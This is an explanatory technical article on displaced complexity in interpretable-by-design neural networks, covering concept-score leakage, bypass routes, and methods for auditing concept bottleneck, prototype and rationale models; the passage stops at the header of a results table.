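# Displaced complexity in interpretable-by-design neural networks

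## Interpretable-by-design networks and the parts they leave unread

An interpretable-by-design neural network has one part that a person can read directly. This readable part may be a list of scores for named concepts, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", a set of matching example images, a few highlighted words, or neurons with clear meanings. Everything else that affects the output is the unread part, which is usually much larger. Displaced complexity is computation or information that affects the output through the unread part, whether it moved there from the readable part or was never in the readable part. A model with a lot of displaced complexity can have a readable part that looks simple and still be about as hard to understand as any other network.

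A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing every negative value with zero. It then passes the resulting list to the next layer. Each number in that list is the activation of one neuron. The encoder is the series of layers that turns the raw input (pixels, or numbers standing for pieces of words) into internal features.

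Training starts from more or less arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to lower the loss, a formula that measures the error on labelled examples. End-to-end training adjusts every layer from raw input to final answer together to reduce the error of that answer, and nobody specifies what the numbers in between should stand for. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes how this limits a radiologist who grades knee arthritis with an end-to-end model. She may want to know whether the grade would change if there were no bone spur, but the model has no number labelled "bone spur" for her to change.

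Researchers can explain a finished network, for example by altering parts of the input and watching the output, or they can build the explanation into the network. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two by causal necessity. They count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. This test is useful but lenient, because a component can lie on the path without being the whole path. Gao and colleagues class as intrinsic some models in which information also flows through a side channel. *MonoQPM* (2026), which splits mixed features in an image classifier, notes that inherently interpretable models still frequently rely on further after-the-fact analysis. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently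 Interpretable Language Models*, state that their guarantee covers specified questions about an output and does not make the entire model understandable to a human.

### The common chain and four designs

Most of these models fit one chain, which Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, write in a notation that covers several architectures:

input x → encoder f → features z → readable layer g → readable values p → final layer h → label ŷ

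The network computes ŷ = h(g(f(x))). The final layer h usually computes a weighted sum for each possible label, so a person can inspect its input p, look up the weights and redo this step by hand. The encoder f is typically a full-sized deep network.

In a concept bottleneck model, the readable values are scores for concepts that people have named and annotated in the training data. Koh and colleagues built one for 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, and another for knee x-rays with ten clinical variables. The input is meant to affect the label only through the concept scores, so a user can correct a mistaken score and see how the label changes. The final layer often receives each score as a continuous number, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls soft concept encoding, but users tend to think of a concept as present or absent.

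A prototype network classifies an input by its resemblance to stored examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, whose encoder turns a bird photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of feature vectors. The readable layer compares these with ten stored vectors per species. Training replaces each stored vector with that of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so each one can be shown as a picture. For one clay-colored sparrow, the similarity to a head prototype of its own species was 3.954, compared with 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The person reads the paired patches and their scores. Chen and colleagues say that the network uses these explanations in classification and that they are not produced afterwards by a separate method. However, the network compares the encoder's vectors, not the pictures the person sees.

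A rationale model highlights part of a text and classifies from that part alone. One network, the selector, marks each word with a 1 or a 0; multiplying the input by this mask leaves the rationale, as *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) sets out. A second network, the predictor, sees only what remains. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two together on beer reviews, with a loss that adds to the prediction error a penalty for every selected word and another for every break between selected stretches. For a five-star rating of a beer's look, the intended rationale is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". No one supplies correct rationales in training. Even so, about 96% of the words that their better selector chose for appearance lay in sentences about appearance. The promise is a short selection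 that suffices for the prediction. Lei and colleagues say openly that they assume a short selection is interpretable and optimize for sufficiency. The common chain fits loosely here, because the part after the readable words is another deep network and not a simple final layer. (Readers of the original should also know that its "generator" is the selector and its "encoder" the predictor.)

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with blocks of neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried to make those neurons readable by changing the function applied to them so that large activations suppress smaller ones. For example, the values (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). In blinded tests, a person reading the texts that activate a neuron could quickly find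 a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%. The gain was smaller in the largest models, and language performance stayed about the same. This method guarantees less than a concept bottleneck does, because the output can still depend on neurons without clear meanings.

### Superposition and LayerNorm

The usual explanation for unreadable neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions spread over many neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. When a network had two dimensions for five features that were often active together, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles. This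 causes interference, where one active feature looks like slight activity in others.

Researchers disagree about how much of this happens in large language models. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples, and estimated that in one open model roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this holds up, ordinary networks are more readable than the designers of interpretable ones had assumed, but it would not show that reading the clear neurons is enough to account for the output.

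LayerNorm is a step that subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides them by their standard deviation:

LN(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x)

LayerNorm discards the overall size of its input, which is the property that matters for an audit. It turns both (0.1, −0.1) and (10, −10) into (1, −1), before the learned rescaling that usually follows. *Softmax Linear Units* adds an extra LayerNorm straight after its new activation function, but the researchers interpret the neurons before that LayerNorm, so the next layer receives different numbers from the ones a person has read.

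### Why complexity moves

Training keeps any change in the weights that lowers the loss, wherever it occurs in the network, but an interpretable design restricts only one part of the network. Information that helps predict the label but does not fit the named concepts can still affect the prediction through the decimals of a concept score, the choice of which words to highlight, or a path that bypasses the readable layer.

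A concept bottleneck model can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the final layer learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of an encoder already trained to predict concepts. Joint training adjusts both together to minimise the label error plus λ times the concept error. Koh and colleagues, who used λ = 0.01 for birds, say joint training lets the model refine its version of the concepts to improve prediction. The species error was 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for a standard network with no concepts. Concept error fell only slightly, from 3.4% to 3.1%. These figures alone don't show whether the joint model recognised the concepts a little better or encoded extra information in their scores.

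A small invented model shows how the second possibility works. Suppose there are two equally common species, A and B, and every bird of either species has dark wings and a long beak. The model has one score for each concept, and its final layer computes

100 × (wing score) + 2 × (beak score) − 64

and answers B if the result is positive and A otherwise. The beak score is always 0.90. The encoder, which processes the whole photograph, produces a wing score of 0.61 for species A and 0.64 for species B. The totals are −1.2 and +1.8, so the model gets every bird right.

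A user who reads anything above 0.5 as "yes" sees "dark wings, long beak" both times. Both concepts are correct on every photograph, but they are identical for the two species, so a classifier given only the true concepts could do no better than chance. If the user rounds the scores to 1, the total is 38 for every bird and the model always predicts B, which is right half the time. The encoder distinguishes the species and passes that information on through a difference of 0.03 in the wing score.

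Training rewards the model for giving the two species different wing scores. Under the standard logarithmic loss, giving both species a score of 0.64 would lower the average concept loss by about 0.02, but the best achievable label loss would then be 0.69 instead of the model's 0.21. With equal weight on the two losses, the different scores reduce the label term of the total loss by about twenty times as much as they raise the concept term. With λ = 0.01, the ratio is about two thousand. Pushing the scores closer to 1 would not solve the problem, because a gap between 0.97 and 0.99 would separate the species equally well with larger weights in the final layer. The incentive would be weaker if the concepts already determined the label, because different scores could then do little to reduce the label loss.

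An incomplete variable name is hard to notice because the arithmetic of the explanation is still correct. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes information about gender that the name doesn't reveal. The variable's computed contribution still correctly predicts the effect of editing it.

Researchers have found displaced complexity in trained models as well as in hypothetical ones. Whether a design can avoid it entirely is a separate question.

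### Three things called complexity

Claims that a design has made a network simpler often do not specify what the design reduced. It could be the information some part of the network carries, the computation the network performs, or the length of a full description of the network.

Information has a standard measure. The entropy of a label Y is the average uncertainty about it before one knows anything else:

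H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Two equally likely species give 1 bit, and 200 equally likely species about 7.6 bits. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(P; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | P)

where H(Y | P) is the average entropy left in Y once P is known. In the invented model, the rounded scores have zero mutual information with the species and the unrounded scores have 1 bit, all there is to know.

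In real networks, researchers often look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read it from internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but a failed probe is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the information may be in a form that a simple classifier cannot extract. Neither result establishes that the network uses the information. Madsen and colleagues point out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the probed feature, and they cite work in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomized embeddings.

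Computation is the work that turns the input into the output, and a network can do a lot of it to produce little information. A single yes-or-no score for "malignant" carries at most one bit, but producing it from a scan may take a hundred layers. To find out which parts of that work matter, researchers use ablation, which means removing a component or holding its value constant to see what changes. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were testing in a large language model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

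Whether that computation is small depends on whether one counts the share of neurons or their number, and a person who wants to follow the computation has to deal with the number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models. As the models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

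A model's description length is the length of the shortest description from which someone could reproduce its behaviour exactly. No general procedure finds that description, so the parameter count (the number of learned values, mostly weights) is often used as a crude substitute for its length. Steerling-8B, a language model built by Madsen and colleagues, shows how little of the description a readable part can cover. Each output score is an exact sum of contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The concept module has 4% of the parameters. Most of the remaining 96% are in the transformer that determines how active each concept is, and the sum does not describe how the transformer determines this.

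The three quantities do not always change together. A lookup table needs almost no computation but a very long description. Rounding the scores in the two-species model removes the one bit they carried about the species, but the encoder keeps all its weights and does the same computation.

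## Setting up the audit: routes, reference levels and controls

To audit an interpretable-by-design network, the auditor first draws a diagram of its computation. The auditor marks what a person reads and at what precision, then marks every quantity that passes from the unread part into anything that affects the output. If a screen shows a concept score as 0.73 and the final layer receives 0.7312, the last two digits are unread. In a rationale model, the person reads the highlighted words, but the predictor may also receive their positions. If a LayerNorm follows the neurons that people interpret, the scale it applies depends on every neuron in the layer, including those nobody examined.

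### Five routes

A route is any path by which the unread part can affect the output without the reader seeing it. Routes can run before the readable part, inside its values, around it, after it (through rescaling), or outside an extracted circuit.

The encoder, which comes before the readable part of the network, can compute a correct value from the wrong evidence. For example, it may score "curved beak" correctly on every photograph by using the plumage. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. The usual version of the CUB bird data gives all images of a species the same concept labels, so an encoder that recognises the species can in effect look up all 112 labels without examining the parts they describe.

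Inside the readable values, a score can carry more than its concept does, like the wing scores of 0.61 and 0.64 in the two-species model. The usual name for this is leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it with mutual information. If C is the true concept, Ĉ the model's version of it and Y the label, the concept leaks label information when

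I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Putting another concept in place of Y gives the condition for leakage between concepts.

A bypass is a path around the readable part of a model. Some concept models compute the label from both the concept scores and an unrestricted representation of the input, usually because the concept list lacks something the task needs. The concept embedding model (CEM) is a less obvious case because it displays a score for each concept but passes a learned vector to the final layer. In the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues audited, each vector has 16 numbers, so the model displays 112 scores but the final layer receives 1,792 numbers.

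After the readable part, a rescaling step such as LayerNorm can enlarge values that a reader took for negligible.

The remaining route concerns circuits, which are small sets of neurons and connections that researchers extract from a network and say carry out one behaviour. The components they leave out still run in the full model and may contribute to that behaviour.

### Counting capacity

A calculation shows which routes can carry enough information to matter. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits. A classifier that relies on a quantity with only M possible values can name at most M species, so its accuracy cannot exceed M/200. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight combinations, which limits accuracy to 4%. Eight concepts have 256 combinations, which is enough to name every species.

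The bird models have 112 yes-or-no concepts, which can carry up to 112 bits, almost fifteen times as many as are needed to specify the label. Rounding the scores therefore does not close the route by itself. When the training labels give each species its own fixed pattern of concepts, a correctly rounded list identifies the species.

An encoder can also pass information about the label through its concept errors. Suppose the true concepts were the same for every bird and so held no information about the species. An encoder that got at most two of the 112 scores wrong on each image would have a concept accuracy of at least 98.2%, but could still produce 1 + 112 + 6,216 = 6,329 different patterns, far more than the 200 needed to identify the species. With soft scores, one concept would be enough, since steps of 0.005 between 0 and 1 give 201 levels. A selector that highlights 10 words out of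 100 has about 17 trillion possible selections, or 44 bits, while a positive-or-negative label needs one bit.

These figures are upper limits on what each route can carry. Arithmetic alone can rule out a route with a low limit, but only measurement can show whether a route with a high limit carries anything.

### Setting a reference level

The reference level is the accuracy that the readable content alone could support, measured independently of the model under test. Without it, an auditor cannot tell whether 70% accuracy is suspicious. For a concept model, the auditor can measure it directly by training ordinary classifiers on the true concept labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained three kinds (a linear model, a small neural network and boosted decision trees) so that the level would not depend on one weak classifier. The best reached about 37% accuracy. They used the labels annotators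 gave to individual images, because species-level labels would have let any classifier use the lookup.

Annotators make mistakes, and yes-or-no labels don't record the degree to which an image shows a feature, so Saralajew and colleagues treat their reference level as the centre of a band, not as a ceiling. Accuracy above the band shows that the model uses additional information, but whether that is a defect depends on what the designers promised. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, a model often needs some leakage to be both accurate and open to correction.

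Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, refine the comparison. They order the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For the first ℓ concepts, they train one linear classifier on the true values and another on the model's predicted values, then subtract the first classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) from the second's. They repeat this for every ℓ, count negative differences as zero, average the results and rescale so that the maximum is 1. A few nearly irrelevant concepts should predict the label badly, so a large gap when ℓ is small is strong evidence of leakage. A gap of zero is weaker evidence that there is no leakage, because errors in recognising the concepts lower the F1 score that leakage raises.

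Probes such as these need controls in both directions. A probe that is too powerful can succeed by its own efforts: *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently expressive one recovers any property computable from the input. Hewitt and Liang's answer, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), was to give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They define

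selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

The control is imperfect because its score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the random task dropped substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, recommends also comparing results with those from random features, because a probe can decode a good deal even from such features.

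A positive control can test whether a probe is too weak. Saralajew and colleagues fitted the same kind of linear probe to the CEM's full concept vectors, and its accuracy came within two percentage points of the model's own. A weak probe is therefore unlikely to explain the lower accuracy they got from the scores alone.

### Closing a route

In one kind of test, the auditor closes a route and measures whether performance drops. This can mean rounding the scores, cutting the side path, freezing LayerNorm's scale or switching off everything outside the circuit. Either inference can be wrong, but a drop indicates that the model relied on something the intervention changed, and no drop suggests that the model wasn't using the route.

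A drop in performance after a route is removed may come from damage unrelated to that route. Later layers can behave erratically on values they never received in training, and removing any large set of components hurts a network. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types. For most of their six tasks, removing the circuit hurt more than removing the random set. They also compared removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits of other tasks. With one of their two extraction methods, removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and neuron blocks did only 0.7 percentage points more damage than removing the other tasks' circuits did on average. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The components were mostly important across tasks, so a random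 control alone would have made the circuits look more task-specific than they were.

If accuracy does not drop after an intervention, the information may have survived it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a two-number example. A layer stores the same yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one reads the second copy perfectly. Whether the model's accuracy collapses depends on which copy the later layers use, but either way the experiment has not tested whether the model needs y.

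Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. The remedy is to delete a direction, fit a new probe, delete the direction it finds, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed 78 to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random sets of equal size removed under 4%. The method erases only information that a linear probe can detect, and in one training run the model still solved the task after the erasure succeeded.

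Other components can also appear to compensate for a removed one, making the removed component look less important than it was. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied language models that classify statements as true or false. One or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect, and many later neurons opposed them even in the intact model. Weakening the main signal also weakened this opposition, so part of the verdict survived without any repair.

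Ahmad and colleagues also show that common ways of switching a neuron off remove different and uncontrolled amounts of signal. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Setting it to 5, the midpoint, removes the distinction, but setting it to 0 gives every statement a stronger "false" signal than false statements normally produce, because 0 is five times as far from the midpoint as 4 is. An auditor should therefore try more than one replacement value.

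Retraining the network after closing one route can open another. A standard concept score is the product of the feature vector's length, the concept weight vector's length and the cosine of the angle between them. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed the feature vector's length and retrained, the average weight vector length rose from 0.98 to 4.30, and the lengths still accounted for 65% of the variation in the scores. If rounded scores differ too much from those the final layer was trained on, refitting only that layer is safer because the frozen encoder cannot learn a new code.

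### Exchanging the displayed content

Another test replaces the content shown to the reader with something irrelevant and repeats the training or evaluation. For a concept model, the replacements can be random words as concept names, or random mixtures of the encoder's features in place of learned concepts. For a prototype network, they are unrelated image patches. If accuracy holds, it did not depend on the meaning of the displayed content.

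Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran this on models that add a concept layer to a finished encoder. On a standard set of images in 100 classes, models with named concepts did only marginally better than random mixtures of the same number. The algebra explains why. Suppose the encoder's features a vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz for a list z of m numbers. A random matrix P with at least m rows and a reversible function σ turn them into "concepts" c = σ(Pa). A later layer can then recover the features exactly:

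a = U (PU)⁺ σ⁻¹(c)

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which here solves the equations for z. Enough meaningless scores are simply the original features in another form.

The outcome of an audit can depend on details of the set-up, such as how the concepts are labelled. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model in which an object detector labels the concepts. When the detector labelled each concept only on images of its assigned species, random words matched the accuracy of an ordinary network while using one or two concepts per prediction. Learning such a concept is nearly the same as learning the species. When the detector labelled every concept on all images, accuracy dropped for both random and real words, and real words came out slightly ahead when each prediction used few concepts. A drop in accuracy after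 random words replace real ones therefore shows that the content of the concepts contributes something, but not that the model uses that content in its ordinary meaning. The comparison is fair only when both versions use the same number of concepts.

The auditor can also replace the trained final layer with the correct rule from concepts to classes, where that rule is known. Schmalwasser and colleagues did this with artificial images of single shapes. All the trained final layers scored 99 to 100%. With the correct rule instead, accuracy fell to 21% for a model that had learned its concepts from visually different images and to 4% for one that relied on an object detector's labels. Guessing would score 2.8%. The trained layers had learned to use whatever information the concept scores contained. Either leakage or poor concept recognition can cause a low result, so the auditor also needs to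 check concept accuracy.

### Removing the named evidence

The last kind of test checks the encoder by removing the evidence named in the readable part and seeing whether the corresponding value changes. Saralajew and colleagues blur the body part that a concept refers to, then compare the change in the concept's score with the changes from blurring a random region and from blurring an unrelated part. A larger drop for the named part shows that the score depends on something there, though perhaps not on the named property, because blurring a wing removes its colour, its shape and any other clue to the species. If the score barely changes, it probably depends on evidence elsewhere, unless the blur was too weak or the same feature is visible twice.

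The shape of the removed region can reveal the correct class. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of blacking out a pair of sunglasses, which leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses. For such classes, blacking out the object reduced accuracy much less than a masking method that hides the outline better did.

Blanked-out inputs also differ from the training data, so accuracy may fall because the inputs are unfamiliar. Retraining on them fixes this but creates a worse problem. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the retrained classifier can infer the class from where the pixels are missing. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) instead train a single evaluator on randomly chosen masks, the principle behind EVAL-X. This evaluator becomes familiar with missing input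 but cannot learn to infer the class from the masks, because random masks contain no information about the label.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that an explanation method with access to the true label can select parts of the input that predict the label better than the whole input does. In their example, a patient with a 55% chance of returning to hospital appears to have an 80% chance once the method removes the word "denies" from "denies chest pain". If a selection predicts the label better on average than the full input does, that is therefore a warning sign of leakage.

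The likeliest route depends on the design, and so does the best place to begin:

| Design | Likeliest route | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with soft scores | Inside the score values | Round the scores, refit only the final layer and compare with the reference level |
| Concept bottleneck with hard scores | Before the scores, in the encoder | Hide the part that a concept names and compare with control regions |
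| Concept embedding model or model with a side path | Around the scores | Predict the label from the scores alone and compare with the model's own accuracy |
| Prototype network | Before the comparison, in the encoder's features | Exchange the displayed patches for irrelevant ones |
| Rationale model | Inside the selection, through which words it picks | Classify the selected words with an evaluator trained on random selections |
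| Readable neurons followed by LayerNorm | After the neurons, through rescaling | Remove small activations while holding LayerNorm's scale fixed |
| Circuit extracted from a language model | Outside the circuit | Keep only the circuit and compare with a random set of the same size and type |

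## Concept scores that carry more than their names say

A concept score, which looks like a degree of confidence in a yes-or-no answer, depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no". The encoder's last step computes a weighted sum of its features, a = w·z + b, and the sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^−a) maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Any image with a above zero counts as a "yes", but the score keeps rising as a increases, so anything that shifts the features can change it. Two birds with equally dark wings may score 0.83 and 0.91 because one is larger or sits against a brighter background. If size or background varies with species, the score for dark wings will also vary with species.

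This can happen even if the encoder never receives the label in training. Joint training adds the incentive already seen in the two-species model, and it acts through the push that training gives to each score. Take a concept with true value c (0 or 1) and score p, and a yes-or-no label y that the final layer predicts as ŷ = σ(vp + d). Each training step moves a in the direction opposite to

λ(p − c) + (ŷ − y) · v · p(1 − p)

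The term with λ comes from the concept loss and is the same for any two images with the same true concept and score. The other term comes from the label loss, and its sign depends on the label. Suppose two dark-winged birds both score 0.9, the model predicts ŷ = 0.5 for both, and v = 2. With λ = 0.01, the concept loss raises a by 0.001 for each bird, in units of the step size. The label loss raises a by 0.09 for the bird with y = 1 and lowers it by 0.09 for the bird with y = 0, so their wing scores separate although their wings are the same. With λ = 1, the concept loss raises a by 0.1 for each bird. Both scores then rise, but a gap still opens because a increases by 0.19 for the first bird and 0.01 for the second.

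*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) shows the result in a small artificial task with two concepts, where the label is "yes" if at least one is true. At λ = 1, the scores for the first concept already formed clusters that depended on the second concept and the label. At λ = 0.01, their distribution resembled the label's more than the concept's. With a cut-off of 0.5, the λ = 1 model had essentially the same concept accuracy as a model with hard scores, so concept accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

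### Predicting parity from digits that never occur

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues raised the problem in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Using saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, they found that an encoder could predict a concept accurately while relying on pixels that were not evidence for it. They also found that jointly trained scores held more information than the concepts, and suggested fixing this by training the encoder without the task label.

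Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested whether concept scores still carry extra information when the encoder is trained on the concepts alone. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so both concepts were false for every image and carried no information about parity. They trained the encoder to predict the two concepts, froze it, and trained a second network to predict parity from its two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

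The "is a 4" and "is a 5" scores preserved part of the layout of the images. The direction in which the images vary most (their first principal component) alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Its correlation was −0.72 with the "is a 4" score and −0.67 with the "is a 5" score.

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, added a control that identifies how the scores carry extra information. They used 3 and 4 as the missing digits and replaced the second network with a rule that classifies each image by a vote of the three training images with the most similar scores. Over ten runs, accuracy averaged 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded scores.

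They also ran the test with the missing digits put back. The true concepts then determine parity for about a fifth of the images, and the rest must be guessed, so the reference accuracy is about 60%. Rounded scores reached 59.6% and soft scores 64.2%, so leakage added less than five points.

Rounding does not always remove the extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues also defined concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of pixel values, so the concepts had no meaning. With one random concept, accuracy at predicting parity for four kinds of digit was 55.8% from hard values and 59.2% from soft scores. With 100 random concepts, it was 78.3% from hard values and 92.4% from soft scores, compared with 99% from the pixels.

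The amount of leakage also depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another artificial task, predicting the label from the true concepts gave 74.5% accuracy. Predicting it from the outputs of an encoder trained only on those concepts gave 95.9% when the outputs were plain weighted sums and 89.5% when they passed through a sigmoid. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that high accuracy from predicted concepts is not evidence that the concepts are related to the label.

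Joint training with a missing concept gave the largest effect. Each example had three independent coordinates, the concepts were their signs, and the label was "yes" if at least two were positive. The model was given only two of the three concepts. When those two signs agree, they determine the label. Otherwise "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the best possible accuracy from the two signs alone is 75%. For small values of λ, the jointly trained model exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing sign with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not help, because that score did not reliably learn the missing concept.

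### Measures of leakage

One measure compares the soft scores S with their rounded versions B:

I(Y; S | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | S, B)

This is the information about the label that the decimals add once the rounded answers are known. It requires no concept annotations.

Parisini and colleagues instead compare each score with the true concept. Their concept-task leakage (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

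Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

They report the average over concepts or pairs. Zero means the scores carry no more information than the true concepts, and 1 is the maximum.

A small example shows how the measures differ. Species A and B are equally common. Dark wings and long beaks each occur in 75% of A and 25% of B, and the two traits are independent within each species. When a trait is present, its score is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. When it is absent, the score is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. Rounding any score correctly shows whether the trait is present, but the exact score also identifies the species.

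- **CTL.** The true wing concept leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the species, so it carries 0.189 bits. The score carries 1 bit. CTL is (1 − 0.189)/1 = 0.811, and it is the same for the beak.
- **Conditional information.** The two rounded answers agree for 62.5% of birds, and one species then has a 90% chance, which leaves 0.469 bits. When they disagree, 1 bit remains. H(Y | B) is 0.625 × 0.469 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.668 bits. The soft scores leave none, so the decimals add 0.668 bits.
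- **ICL.** The true concepts share 0.046 bits and have an entropy of 1 bit each. The scores share 1 bit, the species, and have an entropy of 1.811 bits each. ICL is 1/1.811 − 0.046/1, or about 0.51.
- **F1 gap.** The two concepts are equally relevant, so either can come first in the ordering that Debole and colleagues use. The true concept gives an F1 score of 0.75, averaged over the species, and the best single cut-off on the soft score gives 0.87. The gap at this step is 0.12.

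The F1 gap is small because it is measured with linear classifiers. The four score values, from high to low, belong to A, B, A and B, so no single cut-off can separate A from B. A more flexible final layer could use the whole bit of information.

Conditional information counts justified uncertainty as leakage. If photographs of one species are often blurred, a wing score near 0.5 is evidence about the species, even though it is the right score for a wing that is hard to see. Conditional information also misses leakage through wrong concept predictions. If an encoder consistently gives the wrong value of a concept for one species, the rounded score also carries information about the label, so the measure doesn't count it. CTL would detect this leakage because it uses the true concept as its baseline.

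However, CTL examines one concept at a time. Suppose the last digits of two scores match for species A and differ for species B, and each digit alone is random. Each score then has a CTL of zero, even though the pair identifies the species. Averaging can also hide a leak. If one concept out of 112 revealed the label completely and the others leaked nothing, the average CTL would be at most 1/112, or about 0.009, so an auditor should check each concept's CTL as well as the average. ICL is limited to pairs in the same way, and it does not show what information two scores share. In the example above they share the species, so most of the ICL is label leakage measured a second time.

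All of these quantities must be estimated from a finite sample. Parisini and colleagues use a method based on the distances between neighbouring data points, and its bias depends on how many numbers make up each representation. They therefore do not subtract the information in a one-number concept from that in a concept embedding model's vector, and they compare such vectors only between models. Replacing negative values with zero also biases the estimates upward. If a clean concept gives estimates of +0.02 and −0.02 in two samples, the average becomes 0.01 instead of zero. Parisini and colleagues found that CTL and ICL did not differ significantly from zero for models with hard scores.

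An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, did less well. For every pair of concepts, it trains a small network to predict the true value of one concept from the score of the other, then compares the resulting AUCs with those obtained using true values as inputs. It gave clearly positive values for hard-score models, and its results varied so much between runs on the same model that it often could not rank two models.

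Published figures are not always comparable either. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide both parts of ICL by the entropies of the predicted scores. This gives 0.53 instead of 0.51 in the example.

### A near-zero score from a model that uses the image

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) calculated CTL and ICL for four architectures on pictures of two types of invented robot. A known rule based on body parts determines the type. The concept list was deliberately incomplete, naming six kinds of foot while the test images contained ten.

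The CBM and CEM are the designs described earlier. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM, an energy-based model, learns the concepts and the label together from one encoding of the image. The leakage figures come from one training run and the accuracies from ten. The last column gives accuracy after the researchers supplied the true value of every concept for the robots whose predicted type was most likely to change.

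| Model | CTL | ICL | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
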